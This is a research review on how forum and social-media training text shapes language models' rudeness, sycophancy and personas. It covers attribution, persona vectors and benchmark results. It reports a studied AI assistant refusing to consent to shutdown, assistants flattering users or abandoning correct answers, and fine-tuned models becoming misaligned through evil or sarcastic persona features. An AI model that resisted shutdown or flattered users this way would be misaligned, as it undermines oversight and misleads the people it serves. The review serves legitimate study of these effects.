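Junk posts lowered the reasoning score by 14.9 points under the engagement definition and 8.9 under the quality definition, compared with control posts. Most of the wrong answers included no reasoning, so the model may have learned the posts' brevity as much as their content. But when Xing and colleagues separated the two parts of the engagement definition, popularity lowered the score more than shortness did (16.6 points against 10.0).

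Training on control posts raised the risk score from 61.4 to 68.0 under one definition of junk and to 83.8 under the quality definition, where junk added only 0.6 points more. Nearly all of the increase under that definition therefore came from further training a finished assistant on tweets of any kind, which can weaken its earlier safety training. Without the control, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the junk.

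The personality results don't show a consistent effect of junk. Agreeableness fell and narcissism rose under one definition of junk, and the reverse happened under the other. Psychopathy rose sharply even with control posts, and it was lower with a mixture of 80% junk defined by quality (9.3) than with no junk. These scores come from multiple-choice questions about imagined situations, so they are weak evidence of how the model would treat someone in conversation.

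Some of the damage remained after ten times as much instruction training, with the model trained on engagement junk still scoring 17.3 points below the original on reasoning. Commercial post-training uses far more data and other methods, so the result doesn't show that such effects would survive it. The experiment also added the text to a finished assistant, whereas most forum text is included from the start of training, mixed with trillions of other tokens.

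### What toxicity classifiers miss

Except for the Brain Rot study, these experiments use classifiers to identify hostile text. Perspective API defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its developers trained it on comments from Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and other news sites, which may not reflect the manners of a 1990s newsgroup.

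Gehman and colleagues warn that Perspective API, the toxicity classifier they used, depends too much on swearwords and slurs. It can overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man" and of text in African American English, and it can miss subtler hostility. Three of the researchers agreed with its judgments on 88% of a sample of web documents, but only 80% of a sample of text by GPT-2.

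Classifiers also disagree with one another. Shankaran and Sharma compared Perspective API with a classifier trained on ToxiGen on about 104,000 Reddit comments. The two classifiers agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.6 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Perspective API scored one punning insult at 0.02, while the other classifier scored it at 0.98.

Usenet would be especially difficult for such classifiers. *Classification of Flames in Computer Mediated Communications* (2012) separates direct flaming, such as name-calling and swearing, from indirect flaming. A classifier should catch most direct flaming. It would probably miss "Perhaps you could read the FAQ before favouring us with another question", because it contains no rude words, and it might flag "Damn, that's a good answer". The reply "False." is harmless after a trivia question and rather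 cold after a beginner's mistake, but a program that scores one message at a time can't distinguish these cases.

Errors in toxicity scores could distort a comparison between training sets. Suppose half the hostile replies in a newsgroup contain rude words, the other half are sarcastic without them, and a model learns to reproduce both kinds. Removing the posts with high scores from the training data would considerably reduce the model's measured toxicity but leave it just as sarcastic.

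### From 4chan to a flame war

The 4chan board that Li and colleagues used is an extreme case. Its posters are anonymous, and hostility is so common that the researchers could treat nearly all its text as toxic. Many Usenet posters used their own names, met the same people repeatedly and could be polite in one article and furious in the next. A model can recognise 4chan text by its vocabulary and subjects, and so keep its manner separate from that of other sources, but in a programming newsgroup an insult and a helpful answer may be about the same compiler error. Training on such newsgroups could make a model more likely to be hostile in ordinary technical conversation, or it could teach finer distinctions about when people become hostile, and we can't tell which from the 4chan results.

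The targets also differ. ToxiGen tests for hateful statements about groups of people, while someone who writes a flame usually attacks the person they are answering, so an assistant could avoid every slur and still treat its user with contempt.

People in a flame war may insult each other but also quote a claim, explain why it is wrong and provide evidence. Removing the whole exchange could therefore remove examples of people disagreeing at length from the training data. These experiments do not show whether this would make an assistant too agreeable, because none of them measured how often a model corrects a mistaken user.

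Li and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues and Gehman and colleagues also did not measure escalation. They all scored single continuations, with no second turn. The tables above therefore would not show whether a model was civil at first and became hostile after three rude messages, or started hostile and apologised as soon as the user objected.

To test this, researchers could give models some conversations in which a simulated user becomes steadily ruder and others in which the user stays polite. People who had read the whole conversation could rate each reply for rudeness and sarcasm, and note whether it corrected a mistake. Following the Reddit regression, researchers could then measure how much ruder a reply becomes when the message before it is ruder. A model that had learned to return hostility would become clearly ruder as the user did, while one that had only picked up a blunt manner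 would be about equally blunt to everyone.

The training sets should include three versions of the same real newsgroups, one with the flame wars intact, one with the hostile sentences removed, and one with the hostile threads removed. Researchers would have to match the amount of text across the sets and repeat the tests after post-training, since the 4chan experiment showed that a more hostile base model can become a less hostile assistant.

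## Tracing conversational traits inside models to their data

Researchers can also start from a behaviour in a trained model and trace it back to the training text. Attribution methods estimate how much individual training documents contributed to an output. Researchers who study representations look for the pattern of activations that corresponds to a trait such as rudeness, then examine when it formed or which texts activate it. None of the studies below used a Usenet archive, and most of the text they used came from general web crawls.

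### Influence functions

Suppose a model gives a curt reply, and a researcher wants to know whether one Usenet article made that reply more likely. The direct test is to train the model again with a second copy of the article, which would cost far too much to do for every article in a corpus. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

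Here *z* is the article, *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *L* is the training penalty, and *f* is the quantity to be explained, such as the log-probability of the curt reply. The last term lists how the penalty on the article would change if each parameter rose slightly, so with the minus sign it gives the direction in which training on the article moves the parameters. *H*, the Hessian, describes how steeply the average penalty on the whole corpus rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse shrinks any change that would raise that average steeply. The first term measures how the remaining change affects the reply's log-probability. A positive result means that another copy of the article would make the reply more likely.

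The formula is easy to check for a model whose only parameter is its prediction of the next reply's rudeness, with half the squared error as the loss. After training on 100 replies with an average rudeness of 0.2, the model predicts 0.2. *H* is 1, and a new reply with a rudeness of 1 has an influence of 0.8. Dividing by the 100 replies gives a predicted rise of 0.008. Retraining on all 101 replies gives their average, 0.2079, which is an actual rise of 0.0079.

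For a language model, *H* has far too many entries to compute exactly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation that let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from the previous record of 300 million.

One test case in "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses a person's request that it consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages only shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages shared a theme with the refusal instead. In a science-fiction scene, a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and in another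 story a man dying of thirst faces a snake. In a third passage, someone with chronic illnesses writes an argument between Body, Brain and Bowels, with the speaker's name before each turn. This passage reads like a blog or forum post, but the other two are fiction, so a model may well draw on stories when it writes an assistant's side of a conversation.

Grosse and colleagues found that examples or descriptions of similar behaviour had the most influence on role-play, which suggests imitation rather than planning. Influence was spread over many passages, so a search for the one thread that made a model sarcastic would probably fail, even if threads as a group had made it so.

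Surprisingly, a training passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. Top-posted emails may therefore teach a model less about how to answer a question than bottom-posted or interleaved ones do.

Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. They analysed pretrained models, although a fine-tuned assistant had written the shutdown dialogue, so their estimates omit any effect of post-training on the refusal. They also left out the attention layers, which contain the induction heads that copy text, and they expect influence functions to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of new circuits. Because of these last two limits, their results can't show whether quotation in forum threads teaches a model to copy.

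### Matching text

Searching the training data for the model's exact words takes less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per reply. It is fast because it uses a suffix array, the kind of sorted list of text positions that Lee and colleagues used for deduplication.

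The tool finds the longest runs of words in a reply that also occur in the training data. It keeps the runs whose words are jointly the rarest, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. If an OLMo model wrote "Let the soil dry out between waterings", the tool might find Tom's post along with many gardening pages. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the reply. The model could have written the sentence without training on Tom's post, and the post could also have influenced replies that share none of its wording.

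Several design choices also make the tool a poor detector of dialogue habits. It favours rare words and long runs, so it will usually discard a phrase like "Hope this helps". A run can't continue past a full stop or line break, so the tool can't match the pattern of a quotation followed by an answer. Small changes in wording also disrupt matching. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in a piece of code broke the longer matches into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. A habit of contradicting people would be hard to match too, because it can appear in completely different words each time.

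### Why deleting influential documents may change little

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, support attribution but describe its limits. They point out that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the training mixture are different interventions, and an estimate for one doesn't hold for the others. An influence function estimates the effect of a small change in weight. Training a model without Usenet would mean replacing it, because developers would fill the gap with other text. Adding up the scores of all the Usenet articles wouldn't show whether that model would be more polite, since the effect of a group can differ from the sum of its members' scores.

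In a 2025 experiment, Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to find the sources of toxicity in a small Pythia model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but raised the model's perplexity by 21%. The document scores had mixed together toxic passages, odd words in harmless text, and common function words that happened to occur in the test prompts. When the researchers instead penalised the model for learning roughly 2% of the tokens, chosen from dense clusters with high scores, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten in models with up to a billion parameters.

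A forum page could easily have the same problem, since it may contain 50 helpful posts and one insult. A document score would average over all the posts, while a token score could pick out the insult.

Matlin and colleagues also note that discourse structure, source identity and shared vocabulary can each produce the same attribution score. If Reddit threads scored highly for a sarcastic reply, the cause might be their back-and-forth form, something particular to Reddit, or a few words shared with the reply. Identifying the cause would require a test that varied these factors separately.

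### How to compute a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for four traits in OLMo-3-7B: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with people whether or not they are right), impoliteness and humor. Because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, they adapted other researchers' method for finished assistants by giving the model descriptions of a character to continue.

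For impoliteness, the procedure goes like this:

1. Describe a man called Alex who has no patience for social niceties, then add the start of a situation, such as somebody asking him to explain something basic again. Let the model continue the text.
2. Do the same with a description of Alex as warm and patient.
3. Have another language model score each continuation from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and keep those that score above 50 on both.
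4. Average the activations at one layer over the words of the rude continuations, and separately over those of the polite ones.
5. Subtract the polite average from the rude one.

The result is the persona vector:

*v* = *h̄*(rude) − *h̄*(polite)

To test it, the researchers steer the model by adding the vector to its activations as it writes:

*h* ← *h* + *c* × *μ* × *v* / ‖*v*‖

Dividing by ‖*v*‖ gives the vector a length of 1, and *μ* is the typical length of the activations at that layer. For impoliteness, *c* was 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. If the model then writes ruder text in situations unrelated to the original ones, the vector captures something about rudeness in general. The real vectors changed the scores three to ten times as much as random vectors of the same length, which had little effect.

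### When the directions form

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated this at 17 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens of training. The earliest usable vectors came from the checkpoint at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model's text was too incoherent or didn't express the traits, so the directions may have existed before they could be extracted. Humour, however, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

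Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant, although the vectors changed a good deal over the rest of training. The cosine similarity between the earliest and final vectors was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Results were broadly similar in Apertus-8B, another open model, whose first available checkpoint was at 210 billion tokens, but its early vectors for evil had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

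Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on demonstrations of good answers, weakened only the impoliteness vector. The researchers attribute this to the polite style of the demonstrations. The evil and sycophancy vectors weakened later, during direct preference optimization. These measurements show how far steering at a fixed strength could move the model's behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence of how rude or sycophantic the assistant was without steering.

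The study shows when the traits became available but not which documents produced them, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues leave to future work. The early date reveals little about the source because developers normally shuffle pretraining text, so the first 13 billion tokens should resemble a small sample of the whole corpus. If 2.7% to 3.67% of those tokens were conversation, as in the estimates for RedPajama's web pages, the model had already trained on 350 to 480 million tokens of conversation. It had also trained on plenty of blogs, stories and news.

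A further test suggests that a model's conversational traits can come from text that isn't conversation. The researchers extracted the evil vector separately from character descriptions, short stories, and dialogues between Alex and a friend or colleague. The three vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.5, yet each worked on the other kinds of text. The vector from stories raised the evil score in dialogues by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the vector from dialogues. The order reversed when a different language model judged the results, so this doesn't establish that stories work better. The story vector clearly does affect dialogue, though, so a model might learn cruelty from novels and then be cruel in a chat. The researchers made this comparison only for evil, so it may not hold for ordinary rudeness.

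### Scoring the training data for sycophancy

Once researchers have a direction, they can measure how strongly different training texts activate it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy in three models with open training recipes in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They built the direction from multiple-choice questions in which a person states an opinion and one answer agrees with it. They then averaged the model's activations over each training example and measured how far this average lay along the direction. They set zero at the mean for all the examples they scored.

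| Training text | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | −0.069 | −0.077 | −0.034 (substitute corpus) |
| Midtraining | +0.020 | −0.021 | Not scored |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Preference data | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |

Pretraining text scored lowest in all three models, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model contained demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. Behavioural tests were consistent with this, as the models already had at least 92% of their final sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

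The researchers also scored Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit replies ranked by votes. It scored lower than both the demonstrations and the preference data for every model. This is some evidence against the idea that Reddit data causes sycophancy, and it fits the impression that strangers online are quick to disagree.

However, the scores may partly reflect tone and format. High-scoring examples often contained cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad", while low-scoring ones were drier. The researchers scored pretraining documents as plain text and the demonstrations as chats, so some of the gap could come from the format. A small part of the corpus could also score very differently from the low average, and the researchers did not score forum pages within the pretraining text separately. Yang and colleagues describe the measure as suggestive rather than proof of cause.

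A single direction is also imprecise. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that one direction can make a model more or less sycophantic but can't separate the different kinds of sycophancy. If a "Me Too" post and elaborate flattery both activate that direction, researchers can't tell from the scores which of them a model learned from.

### Web pages that activate sarcasm

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched for the documents behind the traits that appear in emergent misalignment. This is when a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that the fine-tuning strengthens villainous or mocking personas that the model learned in pretraining.

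To find these personas, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. They compared models fine-tuned on harmful and harmless advice, picked out features that had become more active, and steered the models with them. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, was associated with requests to act as an uncensored or evil assistant, and steering with it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned. For sarcasm features in Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, the share was between 10% and 11%.

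They then ran one million web documents through the models and, for each of 23 such features, ranked the documents by average activation. The documents were drawn equally from 24 topics in the Common Crawl part of Dolma 3, a mixture of training text for Olmo 3. None of the models had disclosed training data, so these documents were only a stand-in for it.

The top documents were mostly blogs, opinion posts and descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. Vetter and colleagues don't report how many were forum pages, and readers can't work it out from the results because the documents were sampled by topic, not format. Documents that activated the sarcasm features varied widely in topic and had little in common except irony and mockery. For some features, no topic supplied more than 10% of the top documents. If sarcasm is that widespread, removing forums from a corpus would probably leave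 a model with plenty of other examples.

Ranking documents by average activation probably also disadvantages forums. Suppose a thread has 100 posts of equal length, and five of them activate a sarcasm feature at a strength of 10 while the rest don't activate it at all. The thread averages 0.5, so it would rank far below a mildly sarcastic blog post with an activation of 3 throughout, even though the thread contains the sharper remarks and shows what provoked them.

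### Human documents and synthetic answers

To test whether the retrieved documents could cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on them. Training on the raw top 1,000 documents for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the search had found relevant text. But the training did not reliably make the models misbehave, and their answers often came to resemble web pages.

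The researchers then prepared two cleaner versions of the text for three of the features. In the first, a language model added a question before each document and removed menus and other clutter, but kept the human author's content and tone. In the second, GPT-4o mini wrote a new question and answer, using the document only as inspiration. The table gives results for 1,000 examples at the highest training rate. An answer counts as misaligned only if it is also coherent.

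| Fine-tuning text | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned | Gemma 2 9B: incoherent | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned | Gemma 3 27B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents, cleaned | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Random documents | 3.8% | 66.3% | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Synthetic answers from retrieved documents | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic answers from random documents | 3.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

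Content clearly made some difference. Synthetic answers based on retrieved documents produced more misalignment than those based on random documents. The odds of misalignment were about 2.3 times as high across the two models and two training rates. Models trained on synthetic answers based on another model's documents also became misaligned.

The effect of format is harder to judge. The cleaned documents also followed a question, so a question-and-answer layout was not enough by itself. The remaining difference could come from how directly the text answers the question or from the phrasing of machine-written prose. Vetter and colleagues do not resolve this.

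Incoherent answers also complicate the comparison. After training on the cleaned documents, only 26.7% of Gemma 2's answers were coherent, and 8.6% of those were misaligned. The same measure was 7.5% after training on synthetic answers, so the synthetic text no longer had a stronger effect. It still did in Gemma 3, where 11.5% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on synthetic answers, compared with 6.7% after training on the cleaned documents. Gentler training on 500 cleaned documents kept both models coherent, with under 1% of answers misaligned, but synthetic answers also had little effect at that training rate (2.1%).

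For forum text, the result suggests that a model can learn a hostile persona from human writing without adopting it as an assistant, and that later examples written as assistant answers may bring it out. Forum replies fall between human writing and assistant answers because people write them, often in direct answer to a question. The experiment probably included few of them, because the researchers kept only the 1,000 highest-rated pairs for each feature, and their rating instructions gave the lowest score to answers that read like a blog post or forum answer. The researchers also tested fine-tuning, so their results don't show how human-written documents affect a model over the whole of pretraining.

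### Joining the two routes

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) combines attribution with persona vectors. It changes *f* in the influence formula from the probability of a particular reply to the activation of a persona direction on a test prompt. A document can then score highly because it would make the model more sycophantic, even if it shares no words with a sycophantic reply.

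They fine-tuned models on data in which half the examples were harmful, removed the examples with the highest scores, and trained again. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced an "evil" score more than removing examples selected with ordinary influence functions. Measuring how strongly each example activated the direction, much as Vetter and Yang did, was about 20 times faster and often worked about as well as ordinary influence functions. It was also competitive when they filtered real post-training data for safety. All of these experiments involved fine-tuning, so they are less direct evidence that the simpler measure works on pretraining text.

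To run the same check on forums, researchers would have to remove them from an open corpus, pretrain again, and measure the same directions. The 4chan experiment came closest, since it varied a forum source in pretraining and then probed the activations, but it tested only one extreme board. Olmo 3's training data is public, and a first test would take fairly little compute because persona vectors form early. The evil, sycophantic and impolite vectors already worked well at 21 billion tokens, 0.34% of pretraining. Researchers could train several models to that point and a few of them further, since the vectors continue to change.

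Researchers would first have to separate forum pages from comment sections. They would then train one set of models with the forum pages replaced by other pages on the same topics. They would train a second set with an equal amount of fiction removed, because both the shutdown dialogue and the misaligned personas were traced to stories, and a third with random text removed.

Models that start from different random parameters arrange their activations differently, so the angle between their vectors is meaningless. It would be better to extract a new vector from each model and compare when each vector first works, how far it moves the model's behaviour, and how active it is in ordinary conversations without steering.

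If the impolite vector formed just as early and worked just as well without forums, other text would be enough to produce it. If it weakened only when forums were missing, the models should go through the same supervised fine-tuning and then be tested in conversations with people, because fine-tuning suppresses impoliteness and could erase the difference before any user noticed it.

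## How forum-trained chatbots and current assistants behave

Unlike most of the models in the controlled experiments, finished chatbots have gone through all of training and been used in real conversations. But any two of them usually differ in size, data and post-training at once, so the most useful comparisons are between models that share most of their history, such as a Reddit model before and after its developers trained it on polite conversation.

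### Chatbots built from social media

Research chatbots built around 2020 were trained mainly on online discussion. Microsoft trained DialoGPT (2019) on 147 million exchanges from Reddit comment chains, and Google trained Meena (2020) on 341 GB of social media conversations. Facebook trained BlenderBot (2020) on about 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned it on much smaller sets of conversations written by paid workers. Forum dialogue made up half of the training data for LaMDA (2022).

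Microsoft asked people to compare two replies to the same message for relevance, informativeness and how human they seemed. Google asked people to judge, yes or no, whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know" is a sensible reply to almost anything, so Google asked about specificity to catch bland replies, a common fault of early chatbots. Averaged over the two questions, people scored 86%, Meena 79% and DialoGPT 48%.

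The way a model chooses its words can make it bland even if the people it learned from were not. Suppose 2% of posters answer a question with "I don't know" and the other 98% give a thousand different answers, each written by no more than 0.1% of posters. A model that always picks the most probable reply will write "I don't know" every time.

About three quarters of raters said they would rather have a long conversation with BlenderBot than with Meena. BlenderBot still contradicted itself, forgot what people had told it, made up facts and overused stock phrases, such as asking whether someone had any hobbies. That question probably came less from Reddit than from the paid conversations, many of which were between strangers getting to know each other. Facebook also found that people liked the chatbot more when the software forced each reply to be at least 20 tokens long, so the length of its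 answers depended partly on a setting.

Google fine-tuned LaMDA on replies that paid workers had labelled for quality and safety. This brought its conversation closer to human quality, but the model remained below human level on safety and on backing up its claims with sources.

### A chatbot trained on quotations

These systems provide little evidence about quoting, because quoting is rare on Reddit. It is common on Flashback, one of Sweden's largest forums, which shows posts in a single list. In *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model*, Norlund and Stenbom (2021) describe training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a complete, unfiltered copy of the forum, with 55 million posts in almost two million threads. They kept the quotations, each with a line naming the person quoted.

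Norlund and Stenbom report that the model often misquoted earlier posts, and they blocked it from quoting at all during their evaluation. They don't say why it misquoted, but one likely reason is that they cut the threads into records of at most 400 tokens, so the original post was often in a different record from its quotation and the model had nothing to copy from.

The model did pick up other habits of the forum. It tended to write messages like "duplicate thread, locking //mod", which Flashback's moderators post when they close a discussion. A base model can predict a moderator's post as the next message, just as it can predict any other user's. The researchers banned words such as "mod" to deal with this.

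The evaluation used the first two or three posts of 120 threads, replacing the last of these posts with a reply from the model. Two groups of three people judged a mixture of these altered threads and the originals. The table gives the majority verdicts.

| | Model's replies | Real posts |
|---|---|---|
| No sign that a machine wrote it | 68% | 95% |
| Adds information | 48% | 83% |
| Both | 46% | 83% |

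The judges noticed that the model gave short, direct answers and was less likely than real users to give opinions. It also misunderstood questions or drifted to a related subject. In one thread, a user asked for help with the equation 5 sin 4x = 3 sin 2x, and another user pointed out the formula that solves it. The model added that you should multiply both sides by cos(a), which sounds like a helpful forum reply but doesn't help the student solve the equation.

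The model's reserve is surprising, since it was trained on an unfiltered and notoriously opinionated forum. The test may be partly responsible. Norlund and Stenbom used only threads where the real reply was at most 200 characters long, and their method of choosing words was a compromise between short, empty answers and long, rambling ones. They also prevented the model from reusing any three-token sequence from the conversation, which would have stopped it from repeating the other speaker, so we can't tell from the results whether training on quotations had taught it to do so. They didn't measure toxicity, although they warn that the forum contains plenty of toxic material.

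### A Reddit model before and after polite conversation

BlenderBot's developers kept a copy, known as Reddit 2.7B, of the model from before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with the largest OPT model. That model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit along with books, news and web pages. They gave OPT no instructions, only lines of dialogue labelled "Person 1:" and "Person 2:".

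The first two columns of figures show perplexity on two datasets. In ConvAI2, strangers with assigned personalities talk to each other, and in Wizard of Internet, one speaker looks things up online. The other columns show how unsafe a model's replies are in a safety test on subjects of different sensitivity. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Fine-tuned on written dialogues | ConvAI2 | Wizard of Internet | Harmless subjects | Unsafe subjects | Deliberate provocation |
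|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit 2.7B | No | 18.9 | 18.0 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| BlenderBot 1 | Yes | 10.2 | 14.7 | 0.028 | 0.250 | 0.194 |
| OPT-175B | No | 10.8 | 12.0 | 0.033 | 0.567 | 0.283 |

The first two rows come closest to a controlled comparison. Fine-tuning the Reddit model on a fairly small amount of courteous conversation made it far better at predicting such conversation, cut its unsafe score on harmless subjects to less than a tenth, and roughly halved the other two safety scores. A chatbot's everyday manners evidently depend heavily on what its developers do after pretraining.

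OPT predicted conversations almost as well as BlenderBot, and better on Wizard of Internet, without any such fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues were surprised and checked whether the test conversations had leaked into the training data, but found no sign of it. In word overlap with the human replies, however, OPT matched BlenderBot only on ConvAI2 and did worse on the other four collections. OPT was also about 65 times as large as Reddit 2.7B, so its advantage over that model is weak evidence of the value of its other training text.

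Zhang and colleagues describe OPT as only marginally safer than Reddit 2.7B on harmless subjects, but by their own figures its score was nine times lower, where lower is safer. On unsafe subjects, OPT was the worst of the three models. If the figures are right, a model can train on a lot of Reddit and still be civil when the subject is harmless, while responding badly when it is unsafe. A model would behave this way if it had learned when people on forums become hostile as well as how.

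A separate test measured the toxicity of 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. OPT was more toxic than both PaLM and Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues suspect that "unmoderated social media texts" made OPT more familiar with toxic language, and so more likely to produce it. They give the same explanation for OPT's better detection of hate speech. OPT scored 0.667 without examples and 0.812 with several, compared with 0.628 and 0.672 for Davinci.

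This is a reasonable guess, and it agrees with the filtering experiments, in which removing toxic text weakened both abilities. But it doesn't fit PaLM, which was less toxic than OPT even though half of its training data was social media conversation. Something other than the amount of such text must also matter, such as the choice of sites, the filtering or another difference between the models. Zhang and colleagues also note that OpenAI may have added safety controls to the version of Davinci they could access.

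OPT also had trouble with turn-taking, as base models usually do. When people gave it a direct instruction or question, it tended to write a dialogue that began with that prompt instead of following or answering it.

### Assistants as judges of other people's quarrels

Current assistants seldom sound like forum users, and the subreddit r/AmITheAsshole allows an unusually direct comparison. Posters describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole) and vote on one another's replies. The top-voted comment serves as the verdict.

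Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 assistants 2,000 posts whose writers the community had found to be at fault. On average, the assistants sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The paper's 2025 version lists the models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The newest was GPT-5, and the tests ended in August 2025, so the results describe assistants that are more than a year old.

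The 51% figure may not measure flattery alone. The researchers told the models to answer only "YTA" or "NTA", so random answers would have cleared about 50% of the writers. A model with poor moral judgment but no tendency to flatter could get the same score as one that flatters. The human figure is 0% because the researchers picked posts that people had condemned. An average can also hide large differences between models. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found rates from 18% to 65% in an earlier round with eight models.

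A second test separates flattery from bad judgment. In *ELEPHANT* (2026), Cheng, Yu and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the community had judged not in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. A consistent judge should side with only one of them. The models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. Answering by coin toss would produce 25%, and a model that ignored the stories would have to answer "NTA" 69% of the time to reach 48% (0.69 × 0.69 = 0.48). The assistants therefore lean towards whoever is talking to them.

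Forum users might also favor the narrator to some extent, since they too hear only one side. The researchers assume that people would side with the same person whichever party told the story, but GPT-4o's retellings may have made the guilty party more sympathetic. Showing the retellings to human readers would reveal whether the assumption holds.

When assistants could answer freely, they differed from people mostly in manner. Cheng, Yu and colleagues compared the models' answers to about 3,000 general requests for advice with answers from Reddit users and professional advice columnists.

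| Behaviour | Assistants | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the person emotionally | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the person's view of the situation | 88% | 60% |

One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because a park had no bins. A human replied that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins. If forum text had set GPT-4o's tone, its reply would probably have been much more like the human one.

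The human answers to the at-fault posts were the top-voted comments, and r/AmITheAsshole rewards bluntness by design, so the gap between an assistant and an average forum user is probably smaller than the measured one. Scores may also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) repeats the tests through both ordinary chat interfaces and the programming interfaces that researchers normally use, and finds that the results can differ. Wang's student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (2026), found that DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, sided with both parties less often.

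### When the agreeable manner appears

Testing a model at successive stages of training can show whether it was ever as blunt as the forums. Yang and colleagues ran such tests on the three open models whose training data they scored. The first test averages several measures from *ELEPHANT*, including whether the model reassures r/AmITheAsshole posters who were at fault. The second measures how often the model agrees with an opinion the user has just expressed, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures how often the model gives in when the user insists that its correct answer to a factual question is wrong.

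| Test | Model | Base model | After demonstrations | Final assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance and indirectness | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 74.0% |
| Sharing the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
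| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.7% |

Language models become soothing when they are trained on demonstrations. Base models are much less likely to reassure people, which fits the idea that they write more like ordinary people online. But they already lean towards the user's opinions and abandon correct answers more readily than finished assistants do, although Usenet's reputation might suggest they would be stubborn and contrarian.

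A base model may give in because a confident correction with reasons and a citation is often right in ordinary text, so a model trained to predict text would predict that the other speaker accepts it. The model may also repeat the wrong answer from the user's message if it has a strong tendency to copy. Yang and colleagues didn't test these explanations. They also had to discard many garbled replies from the base models, which makes the base-model figures less reliable than the rest.

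Post-training also changes grammar and vocabulary. Alex Reinhart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2025) gave models the opening of a human text, asked them to continue it, and compared their continuations with what the person had written next. The instruction-trained models departed from human style more than the base models did. For example, they used present participle clauses (such as "reflecting a wider trend") at two to five times the human rate. The texts included blogs, fiction, news and film scripts but no forum threads. Even so, the result makes it risky to trace an assistant's style to its pretraining data, because post-training had moved the style further from human writing of every kind they tested.

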